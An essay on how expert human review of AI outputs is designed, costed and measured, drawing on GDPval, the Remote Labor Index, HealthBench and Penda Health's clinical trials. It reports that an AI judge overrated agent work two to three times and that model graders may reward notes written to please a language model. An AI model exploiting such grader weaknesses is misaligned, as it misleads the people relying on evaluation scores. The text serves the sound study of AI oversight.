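Blinding is rarely complete. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from GDPval's filenames but did not change the style or content, and they acknowledge that experts may have guessed where a deliverable came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A team could safely delete a model's name from the text of its output, but rewriting the style is more questionable because experts are supposed to judge style too.

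One way to test the blinding is to ask graders to guess the source of each output after they have finished grading. If there are equal numbers of human and AI replies, guesses that are right about half the time suggest that the blinding worked. A rate of 80% is harder to interpret, because the lawyers may have recognised the assistant's style, or they may have assumed that the worse reply was always the machine's and usually been right. Their written reasons can help show which happened.

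### Collecting written reasons

Each grader should write down what decided the verdict and where in the output it appears. Without reasons, the shop would know that 7 replies failed but not why, and couldn't tell a careful lawyer from one who was guessing.

GDPval's graders had to justify their choices in detail, and OpenAI sorted the justifications into groups. This revealed that GPT-5 had lost mainly because of formatting errors, which a win rate alone would not have shown. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before finishing. The new prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

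Reviewers' reasons can also show which checks don't need an expert. Mazeika and colleagues analysed about 400 evaluations and found that 17.6% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files or similar technical faults and 35.7% were incomplete. A program can check whether a file opens and whether a video is the right length.

Graders have to be able to inspect the evidence, which can mean giving them specialist software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows an example from an architecture project whose client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed. A grader who looked only at the picture might have passed the work.

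### Grading in duplicate and settling splits

With one grader per output, a team can't tell whether a failure reflects the output or the grader. Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use three. If each grader independently gets 10% of pass/fail verdicts wrong (an illustrative figure), the majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. The gain disappears if the graders all make the same mistakes.

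A team can get the same majority verdict with fewer grades by having two people grade every output and a third grade only the outputs they disagree on. When the first two agree, a third vote can't change the majority. In this example, the first two would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of outputs, so the average output needs 2.18 grades instead of 3, about 27% fewer. Real graders may disagree more often. GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

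Before it sees any results, the team has to decide how it will resolve disagreements between the first two graders. Otherwise someone with a stake in the launch may choose, case by case, whichever verdict favors the product. The third grader should reach a verdict before reading what the other two wrote, since a confident explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. The team should also keep the original grades, because agreement figures calculated after adjudication would be far too high.

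Majority voting is a poor way to settle a question of fact. If one lawyer says a reply misstates the deadline and two others noticed no error, someone should look up the deadline. Voting is more useful for matters of judgement, such as whether an explanation is clear enough.

For the shop, two lawyers each reading all 120 replies at ten minutes per reply would take 40 hours in total. If they disagree on a fifth of the replies, the third lawyer would need another 4 hours. At $105 an hour, the average Mercor gave for its experts, the review would cost $4,620, not including the test and the pilot.

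### What GDPval's grading cost

OpenAI's review took far more expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 released tasks and had three experts grade every result. That makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model required at least about 2,000 expert hours.

OpenAI did not report the cost of the review, but the paper's figures allow an estimate. The average released task was worth $398 and took 9.5 hours, or about $42 an hour. At that rate, 1,980 hours would cost about $83,000, and seven models at the same intensity would cost more than $580,000.

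The actual cost was probably higher. The $42 is based on median wages in each occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues say their unusually experienced experts would command more. The time is also an underestimate. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes when an expert graded a task for the first time, at a cost of $86. If every comparison had taken that long, grading one model would have required about 3,600 hours and $170,000. Later comparisons on the same task were probably faster because the expert already knew the files, so the actual total likely lies between the two estimates. Even the first grading took about a quarter of the 404 minutes that a professional needed to do the task.

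A team that only wants an average win rate could spend much less. The uncertainty in the average comes from differences between tasks, between runs of the model and between graders. For T tasks, S runs per task and G graders per run, the variance of the average is approximately

task variance / T + run variance / (T × S) + grader variance / (T × S × G)

Adding tasks shrinks all three terms, while adding graders shrinks only the last. Suppose, for illustration, that the variances are 0.10 for tasks, 0.05 for runs and 0.10 for graders. With GDPval's 220 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is ±4.7 percentage points with three runs and three graders, and ±6.6 points with one run and one grader. The second design needs 220 comparisons instead of 1,980 and costs about $9,000 at $42 an hour.

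With only one grader per output, the team can't measure agreement between graders, so it would still want a second grader to review a random share. A single grader is also unsuitable for the shop, which will publish each reply, so it needs a dependable verdict on each one.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in GDPval's 2025 results, which are now out of date. Experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI trained a model to grade the released tasks, but does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

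### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a more commercial test. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. For each project, graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as the commissioned work and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

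A grader, either a trained worker or a subject expert, reads the brief, opens the professional's deliverable and the AI's, and scores the AI's from 1 to 3 with a written justification. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 means it is as good as the professional's, and a 3 means it is better. Three people grade each deliverable and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

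The graders know which deliverable is the professional's, so the review isn't blind. That may matter little when an AI submits an empty file, but it could matter more when the two versions are close in quality and the grader expects the professional's to be better.

Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average and 20 at most. Three graders together therefore spent about 34 minutes on each deliverable, compared with more than three hours in GDPval. At that rate, grading one AI agent on all 240 projects would take about 137 hours of grader time. The evaluations were probably quick partly because a grader can stop at the first disqualifying fault, and early agents' work had many.

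Graders agreed on 94.4% of the verdicts, but chance could explain much of that agreement because no agent at the time passed more than 2.5% of the projects. If, for illustration, each grader passed 5% of deliverables, Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.41. Graders also compared pairs of AI deliverables to show progress among agents that failed almost every project. In these comparisons, they chose the same one of three answers 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and gave opposite answers only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as deliverables become more complex, and suggest more experienced graders and longer evaluations to counter this.

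Those changes may already be due, because scores have risen quickly. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety had measured 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. With 240 projects, the standard formula gives Fable 5.2's score a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 48%, so its lead over the other two is much too large to be sampling noise.

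The rise since 2025 is due partly to better models and partly to changes in how the agents were run. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI that criticised each deliverable until the agent had fixed it.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge, which it had calibrated on older models. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human graders, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a company that relied on its scores would have expected two to three times as much usable work as it got.

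The results of even a careful expert review apply only to work like the tasks it covers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

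## How often expert graders agree and what they miss

When 12 experts independently scored videos in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38. Alpha works for any number of graders and, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The paper uses the term "gold standard" for people who judge teaching videos against a rubric, and Anthropic uses it for human grading in general. But a gold standard should give the same answer whichever expert applies it, and it should catch the defects that matter.

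### GDPval's 70.8% and the level of chance

The 71% agreement among GDPval's experts sounds much better, but it isn't the share of comparisons in which two experts gave the same verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict 0 if the AI's deliverable lost to the professional's, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win. If two experts give a deliverable the scores H1 and H2, their agreement is

1 − |H1 − H2|

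Matching verdicts count as 1, a tie against a win or a loss as 0.5, and a win against a loss as 0. OpenAI averaged these scores over all pairs of experts who graded the same deliverable, then over the deliverables, and got an agreement rate of 70.8%.

Graders who chose at random would also score well. If they never gave ties and chose wins and losses equally often, they would match half the time and score 50%. If they chose wins, losses and ties equally often, nine pairs of verdicts would be equally likely. Three pairs match and score 1, four combine a tie with a win or loss and score 0.5, and two are opposites and score 0. Average agreement would be (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 9, or about 56%.

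So the experts agreed 15 to 21 percentage points more often than chance would predict. Kappa divides that margin by the largest one possible, which gives a value between 0.34 and 0.42. The exact value depends on how often the experts gave each verdict. For a weak model that loses 80% of its comparisons and never ties, chance agreement alone would be 68%. This may help explain why Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the least capable models. They suggest a different reason, which is that weak models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's.

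The same correction for chance makes OpenAI's automated grader look worse. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than they agreed with one another, but its margin above the same chance levels was only two-thirds to three-quarters of theirs.

An average over nearly 2,000 comparisons can be precise because much of the disagreement between graders cancels out, but a single expert's verdict on a single deliverable is much less dependable.

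Different measures of agreement can give very different impressions of the same answers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of cancer research papers, three experts answered 336 multiple-choice questions about the papers. They reached consensus on 92% of the questions, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34. "Consensus" meant that at least two of the three experts agreed, which would happen 78% of the time if they guessed at random among three options, and every time if there were only two.

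High agreement can also mean that the work was easy to grade. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two legal experts scored AI summaries of court judgments from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For each quality, their scores were within one point of each other at least 89% of the time. But most summaries received the same high grade, so we can't tell from these figures whether the experts would agree about a bad one.

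### Partial credit and objective checks

*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on German university tax-law exams. The official solution to each question is divided into legal statements, each worth a set number of points, and graders can give partial credit. Three people with a background in tax law independently graded 20 of these statements and all gave the same score on only 3. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.367.

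Exact agreement is hard to reach when graders can award partial credit, but this level of disagreement isn't new. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites older research on British psychology degrees. A 1997 study found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory courses, and a 1990 study of university exam answers found 0.47 to 0.72.

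Experts can agree almost perfectly when the criteria leave them little to decide. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of professional work with drawings, maps and scans. Three experts graded AI deliverables for 50 tasks, marking each criterion pass or fail without knowing which model had done the work. Pairs of experts agreed 99.8% of the time, and all three agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. Pairs would have agreed 57.6% of the time by chance, so a large number of easy passes does not explain the result. Singh and colleagues attribute the high agreement to criteria that check facts, such as a calculated value, a tolerance or a required field.

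With criteria this specific, a grader may not need to be a specialist. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded AI answers to legal questions and reached a kappa of 0.88. They attributed this agreement to having the official answer and relevant documents in front of them, which they said made specialised legal training unnecessary.

This consistency takes preparation. An MKA task has 71 criteria on average, and an expert spent three to eight hours collecting the input files, solving the task and writing the rubric. A second expert reviewed each task, but nobody measured whether another architect or accountant would have chosen the same criteria, even though much of the professional judgement goes into writing the rubric. Singh and colleagues also limited the grading study to the more heavily weighted criteria and removed some redundant passes, so the 99.8% may not apply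 to the whole rubric.

Narrow criteria can leave out what matters most. Three lawyers would probably agree on whether one of the online shop's standard replies gives the correct deadline for returning a kettle. They might disagree about whether a worried customer would understand what to do next. Dropping that question would raise agreement without improving the replies. The shop could keep both kinds of criteria and report agreement on each separately. It could then rely on one lawyer for the deadlines and pay for second opinions on clarity.

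### Vague criteria, careless graders and real differences of opinion

Low agreement between graders can come from a vague criterion, a careless grader or a real difference of professional opinion, and each needs a different fix.

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, in which physicians judged whether answers met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians gave a pass 77% of the time. Two graders giving passes at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.36.

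Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when a separate panel of physicians had found no uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity had almost no effect, with disagreement at 13.4%. This may be because physicians who are unsure of a diagnosis can still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty.

A team whose graders disagree should look for the criteria or tasks that attract a large share of the disagreements, then add missing facts or rewrite unclear wording. These fixes are unlikely to eliminate the disagreement, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that such sources of uncertainty explained only about 3% of its variation.

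A careless grader, by contrast, disagrees with the others on many criteria. In the tax-law study, two graders' scores were moderately correlated with each other, while the third's were only weakly correlated with theirs. Twenty statements are too few to show whether the third grader was careless, stricter or the only one who was right, so the team should read that grader's reasons before deciding whether to provide more training or find a replacement.

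Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench grades, and removing the grades of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation came from the particular case or from inconsistency within the same physician, and Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate the two because no physician graded a case twice. A 2017 study they cite suggests that such inconsistency can be large, as pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A team can check for this by giving graders a few of the same outputs again some weeks later.

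Some disagreements remain even after two experts have read the criterion the same way and seen each other's reasons. Suppose one lawyer thinks the shop should tell customers to accept a repair first, while another would tell them to ask for a refund. Both may be legal. A third lawyer's vote would break the tie, but it would only show which view had more support on that panel. As in the pilot, the shop has to choose a position for its own replies. If it only wants to measure quality, it can report the split instead.

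*Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models that includes a guide to working with domain experts, recommends that after grading independently, experts discuss and reconcile only selected cases.

Language models can help find the difficult cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how experts, other people and several language models labelled the same texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time when the models agreed, but only 60% of the time when the models disagreed. A team short of expert time could therefore run several models first and send the texts they disagree on to two experts. The team would still need a second opinion on some of the rest, since models can agree on a wrong answer.

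### Averaging and shared mistakes

Averaging scores, like taking a majority vote, cancels out graders' random slips but not the errors they share. If each grader's random error has a standard deviation of s and all the graders are too generous by b points, the typical error of an average over n graders is

√(b² + s²/n)

If graders mark out of 100 with a random error of 6 points and a shared leniency of 4 (illustrative figures), one grader's typical error is 7.2 points. Averaging four graders' scores reduces the error to 5.0, but averaging a hundred only reduces it to 4.04, because averaging doesn't remove the shared leniency. The last 96 graders mostly make the team more confident in a score that is four points too high.

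In a biology video from a study by Dong and colleagues, the narrator said that DNA is copied in the first stage of cell division, when it is actually copied before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so a majority vote would not have caught the error. The experts had university degrees and teaching experience, but they didn't necessarily know every video's subject, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI judge that the researchers were testing flagged the error.

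Models also share errors. Corsi and colleagues had three models from different companies mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models scored the weakest work too high and the strongest too low, and combining them was not reliably more accurate than using the best single model.

Graders who make the same mistake will still agree with each other, so the team needs a check from outside the panel. For factual questions, it can compare the answers with the text of the law or a textbook. For professional judgements, the shop could ask for a second opinion on a few replies from a lawyer who trained elsewhere or who represents customers instead of retailers.

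### Specialists and lay graders on the same outputs

The case for specialists is strongest for defects that other people don't recognise. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model answer Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They studied whether the answers endorsed the poster's interpretation of events, for example by agreeing that a friend who hadn't replied must be acting out of spite. Such an answer may feel supportive but make the conflict worse.

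Two clinically trained graders and 94 members of the public used versions of the same rubric. About three lay graders rated each answer. Both clinical graders found endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay graders noticed it in 18 of those, or 60%. With so few instances, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%. The lay graders also rated the answers as about equally helpful whether the model was instructed to act as a friend or as a therapist, although it gave more endorsement as a friend.

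The specialists weren't an especially firm standard either, since they agreed with each other on endorsement at a weighted kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 on whether an answer comforted the writer. The 60% covers only the instances that both specialists recognised. Two model graders matched the specialists' average endorsement scores better than the lay average did (0.63 and 0.65, against 0.41), so a tested model may sometimes be a better substitute for a specialist than a group of lay graders.

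Other studies also find that lay graders overlook differences that experts see. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated AI answers to patients' questions. The laypeople rated every model favourably, with little difference between models. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Lay participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that experts considered perfect and the rest. Both studies are small, and the second asked lay participants how confident they felt and how easily they could follow the advice, not whether the advice was correct.

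Specialists are not always necessary. In the three comparisons in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, attentive non-experts disagreed with the original expert labels no more than they disagreed with one another. This result, and the legal answers that the two researchers could grade from an official solution, suggest asking whether someone could apply the standard from written instructions. The shop's customer service staff can check a deadline against a lawyer's list, but they are less likely to notice that a reply omits a right they have never heard of.

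### Fluency, length and suggestions from an AI

Graders also respond to features that have little to do with correctness. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They sometimes rewarded length and fluency in answers that contained contradictions or factual errors.

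In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had polished, most strongly for clarity and excitement. The polished versions may have been clearer. Graders can reasonably prefer good prose, but that preference becomes a bias when it affects their grade for accuracy.

A team can test whether graders reward style by preparing a plain and a polished version of the same answers, with the same facts and errors, and giving each version to different graders. If the polished version scores higher for accuracy, the graders are rewarding style. It may help to have graders check facts and open the references before they grade the writing, and to have them grade each quality separately.

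The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes clinicians more likely to accept a wrong AI recommendation, but found no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence that the suggestion itself influences experts. In an older experiment that the review describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital. But they are a good reason to hide a model's grade until the expert has recorded their own.

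Showing graders the same suggestion can also inflate agreement, because they tend to converge whether it is right or wrong. After Dong and colleagues' experts saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The researchers interpret this rise as evidence that the AI helped. It is weak evidence by itself, but the experts' scores did move closer to the reference answers on average.

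### Measuring the catch rate with planted defects

None of these agreement figures shows how many defects reviewers miss, but planted defects do. Suppose the bank takes 60 credit memos that it has already checked carefully and plants one defect in each of 30. The reviewers know that tests happen, but not when or how many errors to expect. These are the illustrative results:

| Planted defect | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
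|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Claim that the source doesn't support | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Missing risk | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| All defects | 30 | 21 | 70% |

The overall catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 86%. If the reviewers also reject 3 of the 30 sound memos, their false alarm rate is 10%.

The 70% depends on what the bank chose to plant. Suppose that, among real defects, 20% are wrong figures, 30% are unsupported claims and 50% are missing risks. The catch rate for that mix is

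0.20 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.38 ≈ 0.58

To estimate the real mix, the bank could have an analyst redo a few memos from scratch and list what the AI system got wrong.

The catch rate can also be used to correct the defect rate. If reviewers find 7 defective memos among 240 in six months, the apparent rate is 2.9%. At a catch rate of 58%, the likely total is 7 / 0.58, or about 12, so the true rate is closer to 5% and about five defective memos got through. A bank that used 2.9% in the break-even rule would undervalue its reviewers, because that figure leaves out the defects they missed.

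Planted defects also need checking. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, but discarded 8 because the experts had no clear consensus or the error could not be verified from the video alone. The planted defects should vary in size, and the bank must remove them before anyone uses the memos. Reviewers may be more alert than usual if half the memos in a batch are defective, so spreading a few defects over several months would give a more realistic result.

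Measured catch rates are often low. In a study by Dong and colleagues, 12 experts checking a model's grades caught 44% of the 26 remaining errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. The researchers had warned them beforehand that the AI could be wrong. Checking a model's grades isn't quite the same as finding defects in a document.

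Physicians did no better with AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 drafts, 4 of which had planted errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately. That implies a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

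Both results are well below the 70% that Ali and colleagues guessed as an upper limit for fluent drafts with citations. The case for reviewing credit memos still holds, because review paid for itself even at a catch rate of 15%, but many more defects would get through than at a 70% rate.

Human checking can work much better when errors are easier to see. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong on the page. Omissions are harder to spot, according to the review, because the reader has to think of what is missing.

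AI reviewers also miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because they tended to find different errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms.

Adding reviewers of the same kind may therefore do little to catch omissions. It would probably help more if the bank's analyst listed the risks in a loan application before opening the AI's memo, then checked the memo against the list. This takes longer than reading the memo alone, but the chance of catching more omissions is the best argument for paying experts to work through a task themselves before they grade it.

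## Reviewing consequential outputs in medicine and banking

Expert review can measure how often a system goes wrong, as when physicians grade a sample of past consultations. It can also stop a bad output, as when a physician has to approve a prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. Measuring the error rate requires a random sample and blinded graders, who can work slowly. To stop bad outputs, a reviewer has to see every output in time and have the authority to reject it. It is difficult to decide how much measured evidence of good performance justifies dropping the approval step.

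### HealthBench and its successors

When a physician grades an answer by hand, the grade applies only to that answer. HealthBench records physicians' judgement as rubrics that OpenAI can reuse to grade the next model. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

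*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling the parent to seek urgent care, gives 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtracts 8 for suggesting ibuprofen. An answer that only recommends urgent care scores 10/15, or 67%. If it also suggests ibuprofen, it scores 2/15, or 13%.

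Negative points make it harder for a dangerous answer to score well, but don't rule it out. If the same rubric had 60 positive points and an answer earned them all, the ibuprofen would reduce its score only to 87%. The rubric can also miss a mistake that no physician anticipated, and someone has to revise it when medical guidelines change.

Later tests adapt the method to other kinds of work:

- *HealthBench Professional* uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as writing documentation. At least three physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases. OpenAI chose the examples partly because its own models found them difficult, so a score doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.
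- *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese cases with exactly 30 criteria each. It uses two model graders, one of them supervised by physicians.
- PhysicianBench tests AI agents that work in electronic health records. Its 100 cases have 670 checkpoints, and *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that programs check the state of the record while rubrics cover reasoning and documentation.

*InclusionMed* also notes that the length of an answer can influence automated grading. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length.

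### How closely model graders match physicians

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to grade answers against HealthBench's criteria. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as closely as physicians' matched one another's. That is a fairly low standard, because HealthBench's physicians often disagreed. The result suggests that GPT-4.1 can replace a physician when thousands of verdicts are averaged, but not that its verdict on a single answer is reliable.

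Model graders do better when experts decide in advance which answers are acceptable. *DYNAMICDX* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested models on 71 neurological cases with patient videos. Clinical experts who hadn't seen any model's output listed the diagnoses they would accept for each case. A model grader then only had to compare each answer with the list. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of its grades for one of the five models, and the weighted kappa of 0.947 suggests that most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. With only 71 cases, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 83% to 96%.

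### Physicians grade real visits in Kenya

Grading a model's answers to prepared questions against a rubric doesn't show whether the model improves care in a clinic. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested whether care improved with AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow warning for moderate concerns and a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician makes every decision.

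Penda began with a small audit, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda's quality team read 100 randomly chosen outputs from an early version and scored them from 1 (harmful) to 5. One case had too little documentation to judge. Of the other 99, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, so the team found nothing unsafe.

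Penda then gave a redesigned version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, too many for physicians to read, so Korom and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,666. Of the 108 physicians who graded the sample, 29 were from Kenya. None knew which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. They scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

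In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with AI Consult and 57% without it. These rates are high, but in follow-up calls only about 4% of patients in either group said they weren't feeling better after eight days. Fewer than 40% of patients answered, so the comparison is rough. Still, an error on the physicians' scale clearly doesn't always mean that the patient stays ill.

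The graders often disagreed. Two physicians read about a quarter of the sampled visits, and their kappa on whether an error was present ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, despite training, reference examples and regular sessions for questions. Blinding limits the damage. Suppose graders detect a share s of real errors and wrongly report errors in a share f of sound visits. If s and f are the same in both groups, then

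measured difference = true difference × (s − f)

If s were 0.7 and f were 0.3, for example, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 4. Random grading mistakes would therefore tend to hide an improvement rather than create the appearance of one.

Blinding can't guarantee that s and f are equal, though. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. The physicians saw only the records, so some of the improvement may have come from better notes instead of better care.

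Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and o3 grade the visits. Both models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, but their grades mostly showed larger benefits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' grades. The researchers suggest that clinicians responding to a language model's feedback may have learned to write notes that another language model would grade well. A team that chose its grader by agreement alone would have missed this problem. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want an independent result.

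### What the randomised trial added

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a second Penda trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, and checked whether treatment failed within 14 days. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

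Researchers who didn't know which group each patient was in called the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then judged the reported events from summaries that didn't show the patient's group or the AI's advice. Two physicians read each case independently, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. Reading only the reported events took much less expert time than grading every visit.

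Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, even though the trial found no measurable difference in patient outcomes.

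The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 plainly so. Penda's first audit had found no unsafe outputs, but the results aren't directly comparable because that audit covered an earlier version and all kinds of output. Even so, if 1.1% of outputs were plainly unsafe, an audit of 99 would find none about a third of the time.

Having a clinician make the final decision also gave less protection than one might expect. The panel judged 92% of the red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought clinicians were justified in following or disregarding the advice in only 28.4% of cases.

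### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Physician review loosens in three stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported:

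| Patients | Physician's role | What the review can do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Stop a mistake and measure the error rate |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Measure the error rate and correct some mistakes late |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Detect a rise in errors |

The design suits a low-risk treatment. A patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates their skin, so by the break-even rule there is less reason to keep paying a physician to approve every prescription.

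An earlier Utah pilot shows how hard it can be to say when a system has passed the first stage. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 renewals spread evenly over 192 drugs would be little more than one per drug.

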